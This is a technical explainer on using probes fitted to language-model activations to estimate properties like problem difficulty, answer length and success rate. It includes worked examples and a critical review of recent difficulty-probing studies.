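# Estimating difficulty, ambiguity and other properties from a language model's activations

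## How a quantity is read from a model's activations

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Before it writes the first word of a reply, it turns the whole prompt into long lists of numbers called activations. Small predictors called probes, fitted to these activations, can estimate how hard a question is, whether it has more than one reading, how long the answer will be, and whether the text touches on a given subject. They can also estimate facts that the prompt doesn't state, such as the latitude of a city it names. An internal estimate is the value that a probe, or another method of reading activations, returns for a property.

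The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds only its own arithmetic, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an account of probes at Google DeepMind. A simple probe on a vector of 4,096 numbers needs 4,096 multiplications, while a large model needs billions for every token it processes. The estimate is also available before the model starts its reply, early enough to send a hard question to a stronger model or ask the user what an unclear one means. Probes are of scientific interest too, because a probe that works is evidence about what a model has computed, though that evidence needs careful interpretation.

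### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 of them in the case of GPT-3. Most later work follows the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues gave in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each token has one running vector, the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from that vector and adds its output back to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write a layer as two additions:

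$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. The attention step, Attn, moves information from one token to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each token's vector separately. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token, so a prompt of 200 tokens in a model of 40 layers yields 8,000 activations. Each has hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

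Each layer adds to the residual stream, so whatever one layer contributes stays there until a later layer removes it, and a middle layer can hold information that has little to do with the next word. Attention in these models lets a token's vector draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last token's activation can reflect the entire prompt. The individual entries of the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behavior. The place to look for meaning is therefore in directions, which are weighted combinations of many entries.

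### Probes and their targets

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes probing with the following notation. A model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output, and $f_l(x)$ is its internal representation at layer $l$. A probe $g$ is a second, much smaller function that maps $f_l(x)$ to an estimate $\hat z$ of some property $z$. Training adjusts $g$ and keeps $f$ frozen. It doesn't use the model's output unless $z$ is a property of that output.

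The name "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of image-recognition networks and compared these classifiers to thermometers placed at many locations. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99 percent on the raw pixels to 31 percent after the last block. But in a smaller experiment on handwritten digits, probes on an untrained network with random weights still cut the error from 8 percent to 2 percent, so a drop in probe error does not by itself show that the network has learned anything. Belinkov dates the practice to 2015, slightly before the name, when Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties.

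An early example in a language model is *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), from OpenAI. The researchers trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable. When they fitted a sentiment classifier to the network's 4,096 internal units, with a penalty that drives most weights to zero, one unit stood out. A threshold on that unit alone correctly classified 92.30 percent of film reviews as positive or negative, compared with 92.88 percent for all 4,096 units together. The researchers then fixed the unit's value while the network generated text. A high value produced praise and a low value produced complaints, although some of the complaints still contained a kind sentence.

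A probe can recover a quantity that the model never writes, because a reply is a single sequence of tokens and most of what the network computed does not appear in it. Training may also favour activations that are richer than any one reply requires. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, suggest that the best activation for a place name is one that would be useful for any text that might follow, including questions that nobody goes on to ask. The probe is also fitted to labelled examples in human units, which the model lacks. In *Revealing economic facts*, a Bank of England study, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) fitted linear models to the activations of open models for entities such as firms and regions. The linear models often estimated economic and financial figures substantially better than the open models' written answers did, especially for less common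 statistics, and usually needed only a small labelled sample.

The prompt and the model's weights fully determine the activations, so no layer can add information that isn't already in them. Layers change the form of that information, which can make it easier to use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes contain more information, but a person can recognize the lion quickly enough to escape only by looking at the photograph.

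The properties that researchers try to read fall into three groups, and the groups differ in where the labels come from.

- **Properties of the input.** The prompt alone settles these: whether a question is ambiguous, whether a text mentions a subject, how hard people find a problem. Human readers or exam records can supply the labels. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, for example, set questions that lack a time or a place against questions with enough context.
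- **Properties of the coming output.** The length of an answer and its correctness do not exist yet when the probe takes its reading. To obtain labels, a researcher has to let the model answer, often many times, and the labels then hold only for that model and that way of sampling.
- **Properties of the world or the user.** A city's latitude, a firm's revenue or the age of the person typing appears in neither the prompt nor the reply. The labels come from outside records.

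Difficulty belongs to two of these groups. It can mean how many students fail a problem, which is a property of the input, or how often a particular model fails it, which is a property of that model's output. A probe trained on one kind of label may not predict the other.

### From labelled examples to a tested probe

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes the full routine for probes that predict whether a model will solve a mathematics or coding problem. Most other studies follow some version of it.

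To label each question, the researchers sampled several answers and recorded the success rate, the share that were correct. They drew 50 answers per question from the smaller models and five from a larger one. If a model's true success rate on a question is 0.5, an estimate from five answers has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/5} \approx 0.22$, compared with 0.07 for 50 answers. The noise in the five-answer estimates lowers the measured score of even a perfect probe.

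Next, the frozen model processes each prompt once, and the researcher saves the vectors. All later steps reuse these vectors, so the researcher can fit thousands of probes with little compute and without running the model again.

Researchers must also choose a layer and token position, and theory offers little guidance. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried every layer with every token of the suffix that a chat system inserts between the user's message and the reply. This suffix is the same for all prompts, and the model reaches it only after the full question. Gurnee and Tegmark instead used the last token of each name in their data. Their probes improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. For news headlines, they got better results by adding a full stop and reading the activation there, which suggests that the model gathers a summary of a sentence at its closing punctuation.

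A single position can miss a property that might sit anywhere in a long text. In that case the researcher pools, which means combining the vectors or scores of many tokens into one. The simplest rule, used by Zhang and colleagues, is the mean over all $T$ tokens of the prompt:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

The mean dilutes brief signals. If ten tokens in a 1,000-token prompt each score 10 and the rest score zero, the mean is 0.1 and the maximum is 10. Kramár and colleagues compare several rules between these extremes. One takes the highest value of a moving average along the text. Another weights each token by an amount learned from the activations. A third averages the scores within sliding windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Rules that rely on a maximum catch short passages, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm.

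The researcher now fits a probe for each combination of layer, position and settings. With 30 layers, five positions and eight strengths of penalty, there are 1,200 candidates, and the best one will look good partly through luck. Lugoloobi and colleagues therefore set aside a fifth of the training data as a validation set, chose the probe that scored best on it, and ran only that probe on the test data, once. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used the same approach to choose between families of probes across 113 datasets. They chose the method by its validation score before looking at its test score, because choosing by test score would have favoured whichever family had more variants.

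### Three ways to find the weights

Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each entry of the activation by a weight and add up the results. The usual methods differ in how they find the weights.

Ridge regression suits targets on a continuous scale, such as a latitude or a success rate. Stack the activations of $n$ examples as the rows of a matrix $A$ and their labels as a vector $y$. The weights are then

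$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \; \|y - Aw\|^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top y$$

The first term is the squared error on the training examples. The second penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. The penalty is important because when an activation has more entries than there are labelled examples, a probe trained without it could fit its training labels perfectly and still fail on new prompts.

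Logistic regression suits yes-or-no targets. It passes the weighted sum through a curve that runs from 0 to 1 and treats the result as a probability:

$$\hat p = \sigma(w^\top x + b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top x + b)}}$$

Training finds the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the cross-entropy, $-\sum_i \left[ y_i \log \hat p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat p_i) \right]$, usually with a penalty on $\|w\|^2$ as in ridge regression. No simple formula gives the solution, so it has to be found by numerical search, but the problem is convex, so any local minimum the search reaches is also a global minimum.

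Difference of means needs no search at all. The researcher averages the activations of each class and subtracts:

$$w = \mu_1 - \mu_0, \qquad \text{score}(x) = w^\top x$$

A natural threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two averages. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to a 2023 technique by Li and colleagues, who added this direction to activations to change a model's behaviour. Marks and Tegmark later used the same direction as a classifier. The classifier ignores how the entries of an activation vary together, which can reduce its accuracy, but it also has little freedom to overfit a small sample.

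### A worked example

Suppose that activations have only two entries, and that two easy and two hard prompts give the values below. The easy prompts average (1.5, 0.5) and the hard prompts average (4.5, 1.5), so the difference of means is (3, 1). A prompt's score is then three times the first entry of its activation plus the second entry.

| Prompt | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | (1, 0) | 3 |
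| Easy | (2, 1) | 7 |
| Hard | (4, 1) | 13 |
| Hard | (5, 2) | 17 |

The point halfway between the averages is (3, 1), which scores 10, and a threshold of 10 separates the four prompts without error. A new easy prompt at (4, 0) scores 12, so the probe wrongly classifies it as hard. Accuracy over the five prompts is 80 percent, but the ordering is still perfect because both hard prompts score above all three easy ones.

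AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures that ordering. Kantamneni and colleagues define it as the chance that a positive example receives a higher score than a negative one. Here, two hard and three easy prompts make six pairs. The hard prompt has the higher score in all six, so AUROC is 1. A value of 0.5 means that the scores order pairs no better than chance. When AUROC is high but accuracy is poor, the direction is sound but the threshold is in the wrong place, and we can often correct it with a few new labelled examples. Accuracy can also be high when the scores don't separate hard prompts from easy ones. If one prompt in a hundred is hard, a rule that labels every prompt easy is 99 percent accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5.

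The same points illustrate the effect of the ridge penalty. We label easy prompts −1 and hard ones +1, and subtract the overall average (3, 1) from each activation. With $\lambda = 0$, the ridge formula gives the weights (1, −1), which reproduce all four training labels exactly. With $\lambda = 2$, it gives (0.5, 0). As $\lambda$ grows further, the weights shrink and their direction approaches (3, 1), the difference of means. The new easy prompt at (4, 0) scores higher than both hard prompts with the first set of weights, ties with one of them with the second, and scores lower than both in the direction (3, 1). The weights that fit the training data perfectly do worst on the new prompt, and this can't be detected from the training data, so $\lambda$ has to be chosen using validation data.

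Continuous targets call for other measures. Spearman correlation compares two rankings, that of the estimates and that of the true values. If $d_i$ is the gap between the two ranks of example $i$, and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman correlation runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the estimates and the true values, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |y_i - \hat y_i|$, in the units of the target. The two measures can rank probes differently. Suppose three answers have true lengths of 100, 200 and 400 tokens. A probe that estimates 150, 250 and 450 has a Spearman correlation of 1 and an MAE of 50. Another that estimates 190, 180 and 400 has a smaller MAE, about 37, but a correlation of only 0.5, because it swaps the two shortest answers. The first probe is better for serving short jobs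 first, despite its larger error. Many studies also report $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the estimates account for. Like MAE, it depends on the actual values. It is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for a probe that always outputs the average.

### When a weighted sum is not enough

Linear probes work as often as they do because models seem to encode many properties as directions. Barez and colleagues describe the linear representation hypothesis as the claim that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that projecting an activation onto that direction approximates how strongly the concept is present. The weak version of the hypothesis, that this is true of some concepts, has broad support, but there is a growing list of counterexamples to the strong version, that it is true of all concepts.

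If a property lies along a curve, or depends on how two directions combine, a small nonlinear probe may do better than a linear one. The usual choice is an MLP with one hidden layer, $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Gurnee and Tegmark tried one with 256 hidden units and gained very little. When they predicted the locations of places around the world from the largest Llama-2 model's activations, $R^2$ rose from 0.911 with a linear probe to 0.926 with the MLP. They concluded that the information was already available to a linear probe.

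Lugoloobi and colleagues had mixed results with a probe of the same size. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at its highest reasoning setting, the MLP raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.76 for predicting whether a majority vote over five answers would be correct. With the same model and setting, Spearman correlation for predicting the success rate on a set of competition problems dropped from 0.40 with the linear probe to 0.11 with the MLP. Overfitting looks like a better explanation for the drop than their suggestion that the signal may have become less accessible. An MLP of this kind can imitate any linear probe, so it could have matched the 0.40, but training didn't find that solution. The training set contained 640 questions, while an MLP with 256 hidden units has 256 first-layer weights for every entry of the activation. A nonlinear probe makes most sense when there are many labels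 and a linear probe has already fallen short on validation data.

### Decoding, measuring and using a property

A good test score can be evidence for three claims: that the property is decodable from the activations, that the estimate measures this property rather than something correlated with it, and that the model uses the property.

A probe's test score directly supports a claim about decoding. If the probe predicts the labels of prompts it has never seen, the activations contain information that predicts those labels. Barez and colleagues list this among the proper uses of probing, along with comparing layers and generating hypotheses. They warn against concluding from a low score that the information is absent. The probe may have been too simple, the layer poorly chosen, or the labels too few.

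It is harder to establish whether the estimate measures the property it is named after. Suppose both hard prompts in the worked example were also the longest. The scores of 13 and 17 might then reflect length, and accuracy or AUROC computed on similar prompts could not reveal this. Gurnee and Tegmark give a subtler case, in which a model encodes only which country a place is in. A probe trained on latitudes could weight each country's direction by that country's latitude and add up the results. Its estimates would put every city near the centre of its country and score well, although the latitudes would have come from the labels. One check, the control task, refits the same probe to randomly assigned labels to see how much it can memorise. Another compares the probe with a surface baseline, a predictor that sees only simple features of the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues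 that a raw score can be interpreted only relative to a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that the full input could predict. An $R^2$ of 0.6 is impressive if the floor is 0.1 but means almost nothing if the floor is 0.58.

A probe's score does not show that the model uses the property. The probe is trained separately from the model, as Belinkov stresses, and fitting it does not test whether later layers use the same information. Some of what a probe decodes may be left over from earlier processing. To test whether the model uses the property, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model runs and checks whether its behaviour changes. Radford and colleagues did a simple version of this in 2017 when they fixed the value of their sentiment unit and the tone of the generated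 reviews changed to match.

The evidence a project needs depends on its purpose. For a company that wants to send hard questions to a larger model, decoding difficulty from the activations is enough. Even a probe that has learned to detect length will work as long as the hard questions on its service are still long. A researcher who claims that a model represents difficulty first has to rule out length as the explanation. To claim that the model acts on difficulty, the researcher also has to show that changing the representation changes the model's behavior.

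## Difficulty for people and difficulty for the model

A researcher training a probe for difficulty has to choose whether to predict difficulty for people or for the model, and the choice affects how well the probe can perform.

### Two scales of difficulty

Measures of human difficulty often come from item response theory (IRT), a statistical method used in educational testing. The raw percentage of correct answers is a poor measure, because a problem that 30 percent of middle-school entrants solve is easier than one that 30 percent of olympiad candidates solve. IRT therefore gives each test taker $u$ an ability $\theta_u$ and each problem $i$ a difficulty $b_i$. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

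$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_u - b_i)}}$$

A test taker whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73 percent if ability is one unit above the difficulty and 12 percent if it is two units below. Fitting the model means finding the abilities and difficulties that best explain the recorded results.

Many probing studies take their labels from a collection that Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, assembled. Its mathematics part, usually called AMC after the American Mathematics Competitions, has 3,975 problems from those contests and from two harder ones, AIME and HMMT. Many of the problems were originally multiple choice, so the formula includes a chance $c_i$ of guessing correctly:

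$$P(\text{correct}) = c_i + \frac{1 - c_i}{1 + e^{-(\theta_u - b_i)}}$$

With five options and $c_i = 0.2$, a student whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly 60 percent of the time. The data are mostly percentages of students who solved each problem, published by the contest organisers. The fit assumes that entrants at each contest level are equally able from year to year. Ding and colleagues rescaled the difficulties to run from 0 to 1. A question about two people frosting cupcakes at different speeds scores 0.134, and a combinatorics problem about a 16 × 16 table scores 0.784.

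For the model's own difficulty, Lugoloobi and colleagues use the success rate. If $\pi$ is the model with its sampling settings and $q$ is a question, the true rate and its estimate from $K$ sampled answers are

$$s(\pi, q) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid q)}\left[\mathbb{1}(a \text{ is correct})\right], \qquad \hat s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}(a_k \text{ is correct})$$

A low success rate means the question is hard for the model. The rate depends on the settings as well as the question, so a larger reasoning budget can make a hard question easy. It also depends on what counts as success. A model that solves a question 30 percent of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but it has an 83 percent chance of getting at least one of five independent attempts right ($1 - 0.7^5$).

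The estimate $\hat s$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{s(1-s)/K}$, which gives the values of 0.22 for five answers and 0.07 for 50 mentioned earlier for a true rate of 0.5. With five answers, a question of this kind has a 19 percent chance of getting at most one right answer and the same chance of getting at least four. Two equally hard questions can therefore end up with very different labels. The highest correlation that a probe can be expected to reach is the one between the true rates and their estimates:

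$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s) + \mathbb{E}[s(1-s)]/K}}$$

If the true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a probe that predicted each one exactly would have a correlation of 0.85 with estimates from five answers and 0.98 with estimates from 50.

The problem is worse when a researcher wants a list of the hard questions. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) called a question hard if the model solved it at most 10 percent of the time, and checked whether sampling again would produce the same list. They used one of Alibaba's small open Qwen models and 1,023 competition problems. With 8 to 16 answers per question, two lists overlapped by only 0.63 to 0.73 (the questions on both, divided by the questions on either). They project that an overlap of 0.90 would take 242 answers per question. Separately trained copies of the model also disagreed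 about which questions were hard, but sampling one unchanged copy twice produced about 81 percent as much disagreement.

Even with less noise, the two scales would probably not agree closely. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, fitted the simple IRT formula to 32 language models in place of students. The resulting difficulties for the models as a group were only moderately correlated with difficulty for people. The Spearman correlation was 0.55 with problem ratings on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and 0.42 with the five difficulty levels in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

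### Human difficulty in 60 models

*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) is the broadest survey of difficulty probes. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted linear probes to 60 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using five-fold cross-validation on 500 problems from each of three parts of Easy2Hard-Bench. The best probes reached a Spearman correlation of 0.88 on AMC, 0.81 on Codeforces and 0.58 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. These are the highest scores across many layers and token positions, so they're slightly optimistic.

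Larger models gave better probes, but the trend was shallow. Lugoloobi and Russell fitted a power law to the distance from a perfect score:

$$1 - \rho = C \cdot N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.045 for AMC, 0.066 for Codeforces and 0.020 for GSM8K. A model with ten times as many parameters would therefore close about 10 percent of the remaining gap on AMC, 14 percent on Codeforces and less than 5 percent on GSM8K. Size explained 40 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the gap on AMC and 12 percent on GSM8K. On Codeforces, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, could make more difference than size. The score was 0.62 for the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 and 0.65 for the 70-billion base version, but 0.76 for the instruction-tuned 8-billion version. Some of that advantage may arise because the probes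 used activations from the tokens that a chat system adds after the question, and a base model has had little training on those tokens.

A probe can rank problems by how difficult people find them even when the model can't solve them, so the information it uses doesn't come from a successful solution. The AMC score was 0.85 for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 0.88 for the 72-billion-parameter version. In later tests by Lugoloobi and colleagues, the small model solved only 7 percent of a set of AIME problems, even with a majority vote over five answers.

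The AMC labels come from people and the GSM8K labels from language models, so Lugoloobi and Russell also inferred from the gap between 0.88 and 0.58 that models encode difficulty for people better than difficulty for language models. I don't think the comparison can support this, because the problems also differ.

AMC problems range from middle-school exercises to near olympiad level, while GSM8K stays within elementary arithmetic. A narrower range of difficulty lowers the correlation even when the probe is just as precise. If the true difficulties have standard deviation $\sigma$ and the probe's errors have standard deviation $\sigma_e$, the correlation is $\sigma/\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma_e^2}$. With errors of the same size, a probe with a correlation of 0.88 on one set would have a correlation of 0.68 on a set with half the spread and 0.53 on a set with a third of it.

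The GSM8K labels are also an odd measure of difficulty for a model. Ding and colleagues computed them from other models' results on a public leaderboard, not from the probed model's own success rate. They chose which models to include by searching for a group whose ranking of the problems came close to human judgments, so the labels were already adjusted towards human opinion.

### Both targets on the same questions

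In 2026, Lugoloobi and colleagues removed the confound by predicting both human difficulty and model success rate for the same AMC problems. They trained on 640 problems and tested on 2,975. They also fitted two surface baselines, one using only the number of words in the prompt and the other using weighted word counts (TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that appear in few prompts). The Spearman correlations were as follows, with GPT-OSS-20B tested at three levels of reasoning effort.

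| Target and predictor | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPT-OSS-20B, low | GPT-OSS-20B, medium | GPT-OSS-20B, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, word counts | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Human difficulty, length | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Success rate, linear probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
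| Success rate, word counts | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Success rate, length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Human difficulty is clearly easier to predict than model difficulty, and this time the choice of problems can't explain the difference. Label noise can't explain much of it either, at least for the Qwen models, whose success rates come from 50 answers per question.

But word counts alone, without any language model, achieve most of a probe's performance on human difficulty, with a correlation of 0.72 or more. This is probably because the problems come from contests at very different levels, each with its own vocabulary, so distinguishing an AMC 8 problem from an HMMT problem already provides a good deal of information about how hard it is. Activations add 0.09 to 0.15 to the word-count correlation for human difficulty and 0.15 to 0.19 for success rate. Differences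 between correlations are a rough measure, but these are not evidence that activations are especially informative about human difficulty once we allow for the wording.

Predicting the model's success rate on a problem may require working through it, which the model hasn't yet done at the last token of the prompt. A problem's difficulty for students may be easier to judge from its topic and style.

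Lugoloobi and colleagues argue that the success probes pick up difficulty specific to the model. Their best evidence is that these probes predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the human difficulty scores did, at every level of reasoning effort. So the activations contain information about success that the human difficulty scores don't capture. The comparison favours the probes somewhat, since they were fitted to the model's own results and the human scores were not.

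It's less clear that the information concerns this model in particular. A probe could learn, for example, that models of this kind are weak at geometry, and detect geometry in the prompt. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) found some evidence for this with a related target in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*. They measured how many tokens one Qwen model generated on each of 497 olympiad problems, and trained probes to predict that number from the activations of four different models. All four did about equally well, with Spearman correlations of 0.77 to 0.79, so the model that produced the labels had no real advantage. Surface features of the text accounted for about half of the variance in the probes' estimates. The same comparison for success rates would show whether a model's own activations predict its failures better than other models' activations do.

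*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) argues more broadly that most reports of hidden states predicting the outcome of reasoning don't control for problem difficulty. A probe may score well just by separating hard problems from easy ones, which is enough for routing questions between models but is weak evidence that a model monitors its own progress.

Results for yes-or-no success also depend heavily on the baseline. On MATH, probes on the two Qwen2.5-Math models predicted whether a majority vote would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.84, compared with 0.76 to 0.77 for word counts. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, a probe on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B reached 0.91, compared with 0.86 for word counts. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, word counts did slightly better than the probe, at 0.83 against 0.81.

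The success probes partly transfer to other problem sets. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.72 on GSM8K, compared with 0.77 for one trained on GSM8K. The gap was larger with GPT-OSS-20B at high effort, where a probe trained on GSM8K had an AUROC of 0.66 on MATH, compared with 0.86 for one trained on MATH.

### Why success gets harder to predict with longer reasoning

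The success-rate probe's score for GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.50 at medium and 0.40 at high. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning changes how the model represents difficulty, which makes information about success harder for a linear probe to extract. A simpler explanation is that the model fails less often when it reasons for longer, which leaves less variation in success for the probe to predict.

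The share of AMC problems that GPT-OSS-20B solved rose from 60 percent at low effort to 78 percent at medium and 84 percent at high. As more questions reach a perfect success rate, more of them tie for first place. A probe gives nearly every question a different score, so it can't reproduce those ties, and its Spearman correlation suffers. We can work out how much in an extreme case. Suppose the model either always or never solves a given question, and the probe ranks every solved question above every unsolved one. If $p$ is the share of solved questions, the correlation is

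$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

This gives ceilings of 0.85 at low effort, 0.72 at medium and 0.64 at high. The observed correlations are 68, 69 and 63 percent of these ceilings, so most of the fall in correlation disappears when measured relative to the ceiling. Because actual success rates also take values between 0 and 1, the real ceilings are somewhat higher, but they also fall as effort increases, for the same reason.

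The word counts' correlation with success rate also fell, from 0.42 to 0.25, a larger proportional drop than the probe's. A change in the model's representations could not have caused that drop, because the wording of the problems was the same at every level of effort. The activations probably changed little too, because GPT-OSS takes its reasoning level from a line in the system prompt and the probe reads the activations before any reasoning. Human difficulty was also almost equally decodable at all three levels.

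Lugoloobi and colleagues also report that AUROC for predicting whether a majority vote would be correct fell from 0.78 to 0.64, averaged over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025. About four fifths of the fall comes from AIME 2025, which has 30 questions. The model got 28 of them right at high effort, so the AUROC of 0.375 on that set depends on two failures. On MATH, with 5,000 test questions, the probe scored 0.848 at low effort and 0.855 at high effort. The improvement from 0.64 to 0.76 with a nonlinear probe, described earlier, also depends on the two AIME failures. The nonlinear probe did much better than the linear probe on those but worse on both MATH and GSM8K.

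The share of failures doesn't fully explain the drop, because AUROC doesn't depend on it in the way that Spearman correlation does, and the probe's AUROC on AMC still fell from 0.79 to 0.69. The AUROC for word counts fell from 0.69 to 0.63, so both predictors lost about 35 percent of their margin over chance. One possibility is that longer reasoning fixes the predictable failures first, leaving failures that are less related to anything visible in the question. The probe also had fewer failures to learn from. If the training problems resembled the test set, about 100 of the 640 were failures at high effort, compared with 250 at low effort. I think these explanations fit the numbers better than a change in how the model represents difficulty. A direct test would be to predict the high-effort results from the low-effort activations, and if the score is just as low, the labels are responsible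 for the drop.

### Reasoning length follows human difficulty

Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B generated more tokens on problems that people find hard, and that this relationship grew stronger at higher levels of effort. The model wrote at length even when it could reliably solve these problems. They conclude that the length of its reasoning reflects difficulty for people more than the model's own chance of failure.

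The first part of that conclusion is well supported, but the contrast is harder to establish. Longer outputs also went with lower success rates, and this relationship strengthened with effort as well. Problems that are hard for people are on average harder for the model, and they may also take more steps to solve. A long calculation needs many tokens whether or not the model is likely to get it wrong. Separating the two kinds of difficulty would require comparing problems that have the same success rate but differ in human difficulty, and vice versa.

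When a model solves most of the problems it is given, the length of its reasoning is a poor substitute for an estimate of whether it will succeed. A long chain of reasoning may mean only that the problem has many steps.

### What happens during reinforcement learning

Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model samples several answers to each problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. A common version, GRPO, scores each answer relative to the others sampled for the same problem. This training changes which problems the model can solve, so it is a good setting for comparing difficulty for people with difficulty for the model.

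Lugoloobi and Russell trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on 8,890 problems from MATH and fitted new probes to the copy of the model saved after each step. Accuracy on a 500-problem test set rose from 64.7 percent to a peak of 76.2 percent at step 43 of 67. The probe for human difficulty on AMC held steady or improved, with the largest gains in the middle layers. The probe for the GSM8K labels got worse across the early and middle layers, by as much as half in places.

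Lugoloobi and Russell then tested whether probe scores and accuracy moved together beyond the general trend. They removed the linear effect of the training step from both and regressed the residual accuracy on the residual probe score. The slope was +6.66 for AMC and −0.63 for GSM8K, both statistically significant. They suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens the human signal and overwrites the one derived from language models.

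The confound from their survey of 60 models applies here too. The training problems came from MATH, which consists of competition problems and shares some with AMC, whereas GSM8K is elementary arithmetic. Training on competition problems might well preserve distinctions among them and blur those among simple problems, regardless of where the labels came from. Successive copies of one model are far from independent, so the significance tests overstate the evidence. The main result also comes from a single training run of a small model.

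The experiment also did not test the most interesting target, the model's own success rate. The GSM8K labels stayed fixed while the model improved, so a worse score on them is little evidence about whether that success rate became harder to read from the activations. Testing this would require sampling new answers from each saved copy of the model and retraining the probe on the new success rates. The results from Chakma and colleagues suggest that this would take many samples, because noise can easily hide small changes in success rate.

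### Where in the network the signal appears

If word counts can predict human difficulty so well, a probe might mostly be recognising words. Translation partly tests this, because a probe that relies on English vocabulary should fail on Swahili. In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 translate the AMC problems into 20 other languages. They trained a probe on each language at every layer of four models and tested it on unseen problems in all 21 languages.

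The probes transferred well between languages. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average Spearman correlation at the best layer was 0.82 within a language and 0.78 across languages. So the probes can't depend mainly on the words of one language, but they could still depend on the topic or on mathematical notation, since translation preserves both.

The score peaked near layer 30 within a language and near layer 16 across languages. Civelli and colleagues infer that an early signal is shared by all languages and a later one is specific to each language. Using the late layer for transfer between languages lowered the correlation by 0.177, while using the early layer within a language lowered it by only 0.014.

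That second number makes me doubt that there are two separate signals. Probes on later layers predict difficulty only slightly better than a probe halfway through the network. Late-layer probes transfer poorly to other languages, perhaps because those layers prepare the next word in a particular language and the probes pick up features that other languages lack. The "late" signal also isn't late in every model. In Qwen3-8B, the score within a language peaked around layer 14 of 36, and the score across languages peaked around layer 9.

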